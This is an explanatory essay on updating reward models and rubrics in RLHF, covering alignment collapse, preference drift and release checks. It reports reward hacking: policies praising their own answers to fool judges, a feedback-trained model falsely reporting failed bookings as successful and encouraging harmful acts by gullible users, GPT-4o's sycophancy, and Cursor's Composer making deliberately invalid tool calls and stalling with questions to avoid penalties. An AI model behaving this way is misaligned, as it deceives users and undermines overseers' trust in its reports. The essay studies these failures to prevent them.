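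An AI judge that applies written criteria lets a developer change the standard without collecting new labels. The criteria can be principles, which apply to every prompt, or a rubric written for one prompt. In a typical rubric system, the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a program combines the verdicts:

score = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of the positive weights

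A rubric for the carpet question might change like this when people tire of warnings:

| Criterion | Old weight | New weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a method that works | 5 | 5 | yes | yes |
| Warns about bleach | 3 | 0 | yes | no |
| Takes only seconds to read | 1 | 2 | no | yes |

With the old weights, A scores 8/9 (0.89) and B scores 6/9 (0.67). With the new weights, A scores 5/7 (0.71) and B scores 1, so the preferred answer changes from A to B without any new labels.

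The developer can even reuse old verdicts if it stored a separate one for each criterion. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that verdicts on criteria determine which of two answers scores higher, but a preference label doesn't reveal which criteria each answer met. Ordinary preference labels therefore can't be converted to the new standard by changing the weights. New weights also don't help if the rubric lacks the relevant criterion. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) notes that a judge can't apply a criterion that isn't in the rubric. The developer then has to add the criterion and run the judge again.

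A developer who rewrites a rubric to match changed preferences still has to learn from people what has changed, for example that they have tired of warnings. A wrong guess affects every answer at once. But a few hundred human labels may be enough to check a proposed change, far fewer than it takes to retrain a reward model.

### Rubrics revised during training

Researchers have also automated the revision of rubrics. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add criteria while the policy trains. At each step:

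1. The current policy and a comparison policy each write eight answers to a prompt. The comparison policy is either the starting policy or the one from the previous step.
2. A language model compares the answers in eight pairs and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria with weights.
3. The model merges overlapping criteria, which typically leaves about eight new ones.
4. An AI judge scores the answers on the old and new criteria together, and the policy trains on those scores.

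In earlier work that Rezaei and colleagues cite, policies learned to praise their own answers, for instance by announcing that the advice that followed was the most relevant, and this often fooled the judge. Comparing a policy's answers with an older policy's can reveal such habits even if nobody foresaw them, and a new criterion can then reward answers that avoid them.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the method raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 46.4% with fixed human-written rubrics to 55.0%. Adjusted for length, the win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers may explain much of the improvement. Comparing with the starting policy instead gave a win rate of 54.0%, or 31.5% after the adjustment. On held-out prompts with human-written rubrics, the average score rose from 61.0 to 63.2. Adding one fixed list of general requirements to every rubric lowered that score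 to 59.4, which is some evidence that criteria should depend on what the policy writes.

*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) revises the rubric for each prompt by comparing candidate rubrics on synthetic pairs of answers. RLHF with the revised rubrics produced better policies. Each round of revision requires additional compute, and the AI model that compares the answers may misjudge answers it can't verify, such as complex code.

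In both methods, AI models produce the new criteria by examining AI-written answers. These criteria can help a rubric keep up as the policy's answers change, but neither method could detect a change in people's preferences if the answers stayed the same. Neither method provides evidence that revisable rubrics follow changes in human preferences.

### Habits that new criteria don't change

An AI judge may not apply new criteria as their author intended. On the carpet question, A wins on the warning and B on brevity, so a rubric without weights doesn't determine a winner. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested such cases by giving six open-weight models the correct verdicts on five criteria and telling them to withhold a decision whenever each answer was better on at least one criterion. With reasoning switched off, the models still picked a winner in 9% to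 81% of 1,345 conflicts.

In all 577 cases where the models made the same choice in both orders of presentation, they chose the answer that was better on more criteria, even though the instructions banned majority voting. A developer who splits "is brief" into three criteria for such a judge may unintentionally give brevity three votes.

Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem when the judges received exact verdicts and an explicit rule, with two violations in 9,720 judgements. It helped less when they had to read real answers. Under the same kind of rule, GPT-6.1-sol still picked a winner in 16 of 45 cases where human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. It is therefore safer to have the judge give only a verdict on each criterion and have an ordinary program apply the weights.

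Those verdicts can still be biased towards a judge's own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas. Some judges were more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass an answer that failed a criterion if they had written it themselves. On HealthBench, a medical test with more subjective criteria, this bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote of several judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which also used medical answers, seven of eight judges still favoured their own answers without a rubric, so the bias doesn't seem to come from the criteria.

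Rewriting the criteria is therefore unlikely to remove such a bias. The bias matters most where the policy grades its own answers, as in DeepSeek-V4. Before adopting a new rubric, a developer can test it the same way as a challenger model, by having people judge the anchor pairs on which the old and new rubrics pick different winners. The developer can also give the same rubric to a judge from another model family. If changing the judge alters more winners than changing the wording did, the choice of judge needs as much checking as the criteria.

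## Checking for feedback loops before and after release

Keeping a reward model up to date creates two feedback loops. In one, the policy writes the answers used to train the next reward model. In the other, the released policy changes the preferences of the people who supply the labels. Because both loops affect the new labels, a reward model can agree well with those labels while the policy moves in a direction that people would have rejected at the start.

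### When the policy writes the training data

In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Etienne Gauthier, Francis Bach and Michael Jordan treat iterated RLHF as a game in which the policy moves first. The policy writes answers, and the reward model responds by fitting the labels on those answers. A small change to the policy therefore affects its future reward in two ways:

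total gradient = ordinary policy gradient + steering gradient

The ordinary gradient is the direction that raises the policy's average score under the present reward model. The steering gradient accounts for how the policy's new answers will change the reward model at the next retraining, and therefore later scores. Standard RLHF omits the steering gradient because it treats the reward model as fixed.

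The same result can be written for a single answer:

effective reward = present score + change in the policy's average score if this answer got slightly more weight in retraining

Suppose the policy pads its answers and the reward model scores padding too highly. Labeling one more padded answer would lower the scores of padded answers in general, so the second part is negative. A policy trained on the effective reward would therefore pad less.

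A policy trained on the current score alone gets no such warning. It moves towards answers that the reward model overrates. Retraining the reward model on those answers corrects the error, but by then the policy has moved on to other answers that the labels don't cover and that the reward model overrates for a new reason. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure alignment collapse. They also write that retraining reinforces the errors the policy exploits. That seems too strong if the labels are honest, because people who dislike padding will rate padded answers lower.

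Their remedy is a correction to the score. The exact steering term is too expensive to compute for a large model, so they approximate it by the effect that training on an answer would have on that answer's own score:

adjusted score = score − k × (score − true quality)

Here k depends on the strength of the correction and on how easily retraining changes the score. Suppose a padded answer scores 1.3 but has a true quality of 0.5, and a plain answer scores 1.0 with a true quality of 1.1. With k at 0.5, the adjusted scores are 0.9 and 1.05, so the plain answer ranks higher.

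At that setting, the adjusted score is the average of the reward model's score and the true quality, but a developer who knew the true quality wouldn't need a reward model. Gauthier and colleagues therefore also tested a version that estimates the error from the reward model's latest update. If retraining has just cut an answer's score from 1.5 to 1.3, the answer was overrated and probably still is.

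The approximation also changes what the policy is rewarded for. In the original game, the policy maximises the retrained reward model's scores, which aren't the same as human approval. An answer would earn extra reward if training on its label raised the reward model's scores for all answers, whether or not the increase was justified. The approximation removes that incentive because it uses only the answer's own score, so the experiments tested a safer rule than the one in the theorem.

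### The Llama experiment

The main experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, on 500 prompts. For each prompt the policy wrote eight short answers and then trained on the one with the highest score, adjusted or not. Only the last layer of the reward model could change, and a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B replaced the human judges. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the trained policies on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods:

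| Correction, against standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the judge's true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Uses the latest update | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first comparison is uneven because the correction used the judge's opinion of all eight answers, while standard training used the judge's opinion of only the one picked. The second comparison is fairer, but the evidence is weak. Although the estimated error had the right sign for 93% of answers, a lead this large in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time, and there was only one training run of each kind.

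The choice of judge is a bigger problem. The frozen Llama rated an answer by the probability it assigned to the words, and the policy started from that same model. The judge therefore gave higher ratings to whatever the untrained policy was likely to write. A correction that follows this judge closely will also hold the policy near its starting point. Gauthier and colleagues didn't compare any trained policy with the untrained one, so training may simply have damaged the winning policy less.

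### Assumptions, and why retraining often helps

The theorem assumes that the reward model reaches its best fit before each policy update and that its loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Gauthier and colleagues tested the second assumption in a small simulation, and it failed at all 81 checkpoints. The simplified correction still pointed in almost the same direction as the full formula (average cosine similarity 0.96, where 1 means identical direction), so the failure undermines the proof more than the correction itself.

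In that simulation, an "answer" was a list of ten numbers, and true quality had a single peak. The reward model had two layers of 32 units and trained on the 50 most recent samples. Under standard training, the policy first approached the peak and then drifted away. Using 256 units per layer largely prevented this collapse. Training on the 500 most recent samples didn't reliably prevent it, but keeping every sample did.

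These results fit the experiments in which repeated retraining helped, since Wolf and colleagues did best when they kept every batch of labels and restarted the policy each round. Alignment collapse looks like a danger for reward models that are too small or that retain too little of their earlier training.

When users' preferences are changing, training only on recent comparisons or steeply discounting older ones reduces the influence of outdated labels, but also of the only examples of answers that the policy has stopped writing. Developers can keep training on those kinds of answer by having people relabel some of the old pairs according to current preferences.

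### When the model changes its users

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) distinguishes a feedback loop in data from one in people. Model collapse is a loop in data, in which models trained repeatedly on machine-written text lose information about how people write. The loop in people begins earlier, because models influence behaviour before anyone records it as human data. Filtering out machine-written text doesn't remove this influence, because an annotator who types every label by hand may have spent two years getting used to chatbots.

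There is little evidence that this happens at scale. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) found sudden and lasting drops in diversity after releases of new GPT versions, and presented them as the first real-world evidence of such a loop. But a new release can also attract different users with different tasks, which would alter the data even if nobody's views had changed.

Random assignment gives firmer evidence over a shorter period. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. After the first session, people rated the warm versions, which tried to form a relationship, 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to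 like the cold ones. Helpfulness ratings did not show this pattern.

Preference labels usually resemble a first session, because the annotator picks between two answers from a chatbot they have no history with. A reward model trained on such choices will probably overrate warmth for people who use the product daily. Kirk and colleagues draw the same conclusion about training on short-term preferences. Over the month, participants also became sadder about ending the conversations, most of all with the warm versions, even as they found them less engaging. A developer who measured only attachment would have seen success and missed the decline in enjoyment.

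### How the latest labels can reward influence

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to people whose preferences change. The standard version uses one reward function to evaluate every step. In the extended version, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can alter.

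In one published example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates them at first, so showing him the first one gets a reward of −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one gets +100. Suppose leaving him alone gets 0. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises total reward, with each step scored by Bob's preferences at the time, will convert him.

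Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases where a person can move from one state of mind to another but can't return. If the person's average reward after being influenced is higher than the best available without influence, then influence produces more total reward over a long enough period, however much reward is lost at first.

Testing a reward model against fresh labels would not reveal the problem. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he labels conspiracy theories as the better answers, and a reward model retrained on his labels ranks them higher too. If a valid reward model is one that ranks answers as the relevant person would today, this one is valid. Retraining would not end the feedback loop either, because Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

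Ordinary RLHF scores one answer at a time, so the policy gets no reward for what a user will like next month. This rules out the slowest forms of influence during training. But a company can reintroduce a long horizon by testing several versions and releasing the one that keeps the most users after a month. Short horizons also hide delayed harm. For example, clickbait attracts clicks but later erodes users' trust, and Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

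### Whose preferences should count

If a person's preferences change, a developer has to decide which of them to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to that question, and these four matter most for reward models:

| Preferences that count | How a developer might apply them | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | keep the first reward model | entrenches early mistakes |
| Current | retrain on the latest labels | can reward making people easier to please |
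| Later | ask people to judge the whole experience afterwards | ignores what they objected to beforehand |
| Considered | apply a standard that people would endorse on reflection | somebody has to choose the standard |

All eight rules either reward unwanted influence in some cases or are so cautious that they often require the AI to do nothing. The most cautious rule allows an action only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no AI at all. In Bob's case, the only action this rule allows is leaving him alone.

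Real training methods mix these answers, often implicitly. Son and colleagues describe their discounting of old labels as a combination of two. The method treats people's preferences at training time as the ones that matter, then applies them to future users, whose preferences may have changed.

One argument for following users' current preferences is that people change their minds for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose reward model learned from Charlie while he still approved of his unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those habits even when he might have begun to doubt them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an assistant helps a man achieve his ambition of becoming a poet, but he then hates the life. An assistant that followed his original wish would keep him working as a poet. Fixed standards can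 therefore do harm without any manipulation, and a company needs a better reason to overrule its users' current wishes than their earlier preferences.

The case for a fixed standard is that people who have been influenced can't be the only judges of whether the influence was acceptable. A written rule against flattery stays the same even if users come to enjoy flattery, and outsiders can read and criticise the rule. Sometimes users want a fixed rule themselves. In Carroll and colleagues' first example, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food, then asks it for a burger. Ignoring her earlier instruction would defeat its purpose.

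It seems sensible for a developer to follow users' changing preferences on length, format and tone, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. On honesty, flattery and emotional dependence, the developer can keep to a written standard and revise it openly when there are reasons to. For changes that fall between these groups, it can help to know whether the model caused them. If people who haven't used the model have changed in the same way, it probably didn't.

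### Training on thumbs-up clicks

Both loops get stronger when a company uses its customers' reactions as the reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from simulated users. The model learned to report that failed bookings had succeeded when users couldn't see the failure, because admitting the error lowered its ratings. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal.

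In a further test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave everyone else normal advice. The trained models often scored no worse than before on tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Adding safety examples to the training improved the models' test results more than their behaviour. Using a language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

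The vulnerable users in the simulation were easy to spot because their descriptions implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. Real users give less obvious cues, although a chatbot that remembers past conversations may have plenty. The result is a good reason to distrust averages. A reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none from a group that makes up 2% of users (0.98¹⁰⁰), and will typically see two. It is better to sample heavily from people who use the product for hours a day or ask it for personal advice.

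### OpenAI's April 2025 update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together, these changes weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

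As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while a reward based on clicks gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The honest answer wins as long as clicks have less than 40% of the weight. Three changes that each shift 15% of the weight to clicks would all pass when tested alone, but together they would give clicks 45%, and the flattering answer would win.

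OpenAI had several checks in place:

| Check | What it found before release |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | generally good results |
| Trial with a small number of users | users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | not part of the release process |

OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, but the ones that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. The experts' warning was vague. They worried more about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI followed the quantitative results instead of the warning and later called that the wrong decision.

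The trial couldn't have served as an independent check, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up clicks that had become part of the reward. If training makes a model better at earning clicks, a trial that counts clicks will favour it. (The case doesn't show that users' preferences had changed. They may have liked flattery all along, at least for a few days.)

The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good, and to add an opt-in test phase for some releases.

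In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help against flattery that people soon find tiresome, but it wouldn't help with Bob, who is satisfied in the long term.

To train GPT-5, its next main model, OpenAI had a grader score sycophancy in realistic conversations and used the score as a reward. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials on real traffic, the share of sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. If similar graders produced both the reward and these results, some of the improvement could be overoptimisation, so people should also check a sample of the answers.

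### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor runs the shortest feedback loop that a company has described in detail. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from customers' interactions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and updates the model. Customers get the new version only if it shows no significant decline on a set of coding tests. The cycle takes about five hours, so the data come from the current version or one very close to it, and output shift has little time to build up.

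In a trial on users, code edits by the retrained model were 2.28% more likely to survive in the customer's code, and customers sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. But the rewards had loopholes, and Jackson and colleagues describe two that training found:

| What the model did | Why it paid off | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| made deliberately invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail | Cursor discarded examples with invalid calls, so they never earned a bad reward | count them as bad examples |
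| asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits | code it hadn't written couldn't lower its reward | change the reward function |

Monitoring revealed the second loophole by showing a steep fall in the share of responses that contained an edit. A tool call is an instruction to another program, for example to read a file. Invalid calls can also be simple mistakes, which hardly affect the reward for a task with hundreds of calls. For a later model, Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and trained the model to act as it would have with the hint.

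Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real customers are trying to get work done, and that each attempt amounts to a bug report. This is more convincing for code than for conversation, because programmers soon notice when a program doesn't run. They add that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward truly captures what users want. This is true by definition, but both loopholes arose because the reward didn't capture it. Edits might also survive more often because customers trust the model and have stopped reading its code, in which case the metric would improve as oversight got worse.

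Such a fast cycle makes gradual decline easy to miss. At five hours per cycle, a company can release about 34 versions a week. If the editing rate fell by 0.5% with each version, no single comparison with the previous version would look alarming, but after a week the rate would be 16% lower. The company therefore also needs to compare each version with one from weeks earlier.

### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

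Benchmark scores are a weak basis for choosing between an old and a new reward model. Malik and colleagues found only a weak link between scores on their own benchmark and reinforcement learning results, and the link was also weak on other benchmarks. They recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than using the model itself. A developer can then apply that recipe to a model from the policy's own lineage.

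*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks for how well reward models serve individual users. It measured how closely each benchmark's ranking of reward models matched the ranking of the results they produced, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

| Benchmark | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, personalised | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM, personalised | 0.09 | 0.14 |
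| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The new benchmark did much better on a measure that gives most weight to the top of the ranking (0.93 for reinforcement learning, against 0.66 and 0.70). It may therefore help a developer shortlist reward models, but even the best of these rank correlations is too low to be the basis for choosing between two of them.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) attributes the weak link partly to benchmarks containing other models' answers instead of the policy's own. The paper also found that the spread of a reward model's scores matters. Suppose two reward models have the same benchmark accuracy because both rank every pair correctly, but one scores good answers 0.5 higher than bad ones and the other only 0.01 higher. With the KL penalty's β at 0.05, training with the first would ideally multiply the good answer's probability relative to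 the bad one's by about 22,000, while training with the second would multiply it by only 1.2.

For reward models that write out their reasoning, *R-Align* (2026) found that accuracy on the final verdict was again a weak predictor of the trained policies' quality. A score that also considered whether the reasoning was sound correlated at 0.95 with the policies' quality on one benchmark. This is promising, but a developer would still need trustworthy judgements of the reasoning.

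### A release procedure

Before replacing a reward model, the developer runs the old and new versions on the same pairs of answers and reads the pairs on which they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 120 of 1,000 pairs, and the new model prefers the warmer answer in 90 of those. If warmth played no part, that number would rarely exceed 71, so the developer can expect the new model to push the policy toward warmer answers. Annotators can judge which model is closer to people's present preferences, but someone also has to check the disagreements against the written standard, because the annotators may have been influenced too.

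Because benchmarks predict so little, the next step is to train two small policies that differ only in their reward model and have people compare their answers. About 400 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 57% to 43%. The small policies should come from the same lineage as the main one. A larger policy may still exploit loopholes that the small ones miss, so if the comparison reveals no problems, the developer can go ahead with the full training run but needs more evidence before release. If the release includes other changes, the developer also has to test all the changes together. OpenAI's tests fell short because they covered the changes separately.

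People who test the new policy before launch need a way to delay its release based on their impressions alone. One workable rule is that if two testers independently report the same odd behaviour, the release waits until someone has built a test for it. A few days' delay would have been less disruptive for OpenAI than the rollback was. The developer should also evaluate the policy on at least one measure that was not used in the reward, such as experts' ratings of conversations in which users describe a bad decision they are about to make.

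To measure how a new policy changes users' preferences, the developer keeps a randomly chosen group on the old policy for several months after launch and asks both groups to label the same anchor pairs. Suppose both groups start out evenly split between a warm answer and a plain one. Three months later, 60% of people with the new policy prefer the warm answer, compared with 52% of those still on the old policy. Two points of the change would have happened anyway, and the new policy caused the other eight. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 600 labels from each group. The comparison only measures the effect of the new policy relative to the old one, so it would miss any influence they have in common. It also doesn't show whether people learned something or were manipulated, so the developer has to ask them why they changed their minds and whether they are glad they did.

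A week is too short to test whether a preference lasts. At the average rate of change in Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm chatbots would still have led by nearly 10 points after five sessions, and a company that stopped testing then would have concluded that people continued to like warmth.

To be able to roll back a faulty release, the developer stores the previous policy, reward model and system prompt, and practises switching to them. When releases are as frequent as Cursor's, the last good version may be dozens of releases old, so storing only the previous one isn't enough. The developer also needs to mark every label and click collected while the faulty version was live. Otherwise, thumbs-up clicks for flattery will go into the next reward model's training data, and the next policy will learn to flatter again. People's habits are harder to restore, so the held-out group should stay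 in place after a rollback until the two groups' labels match again.
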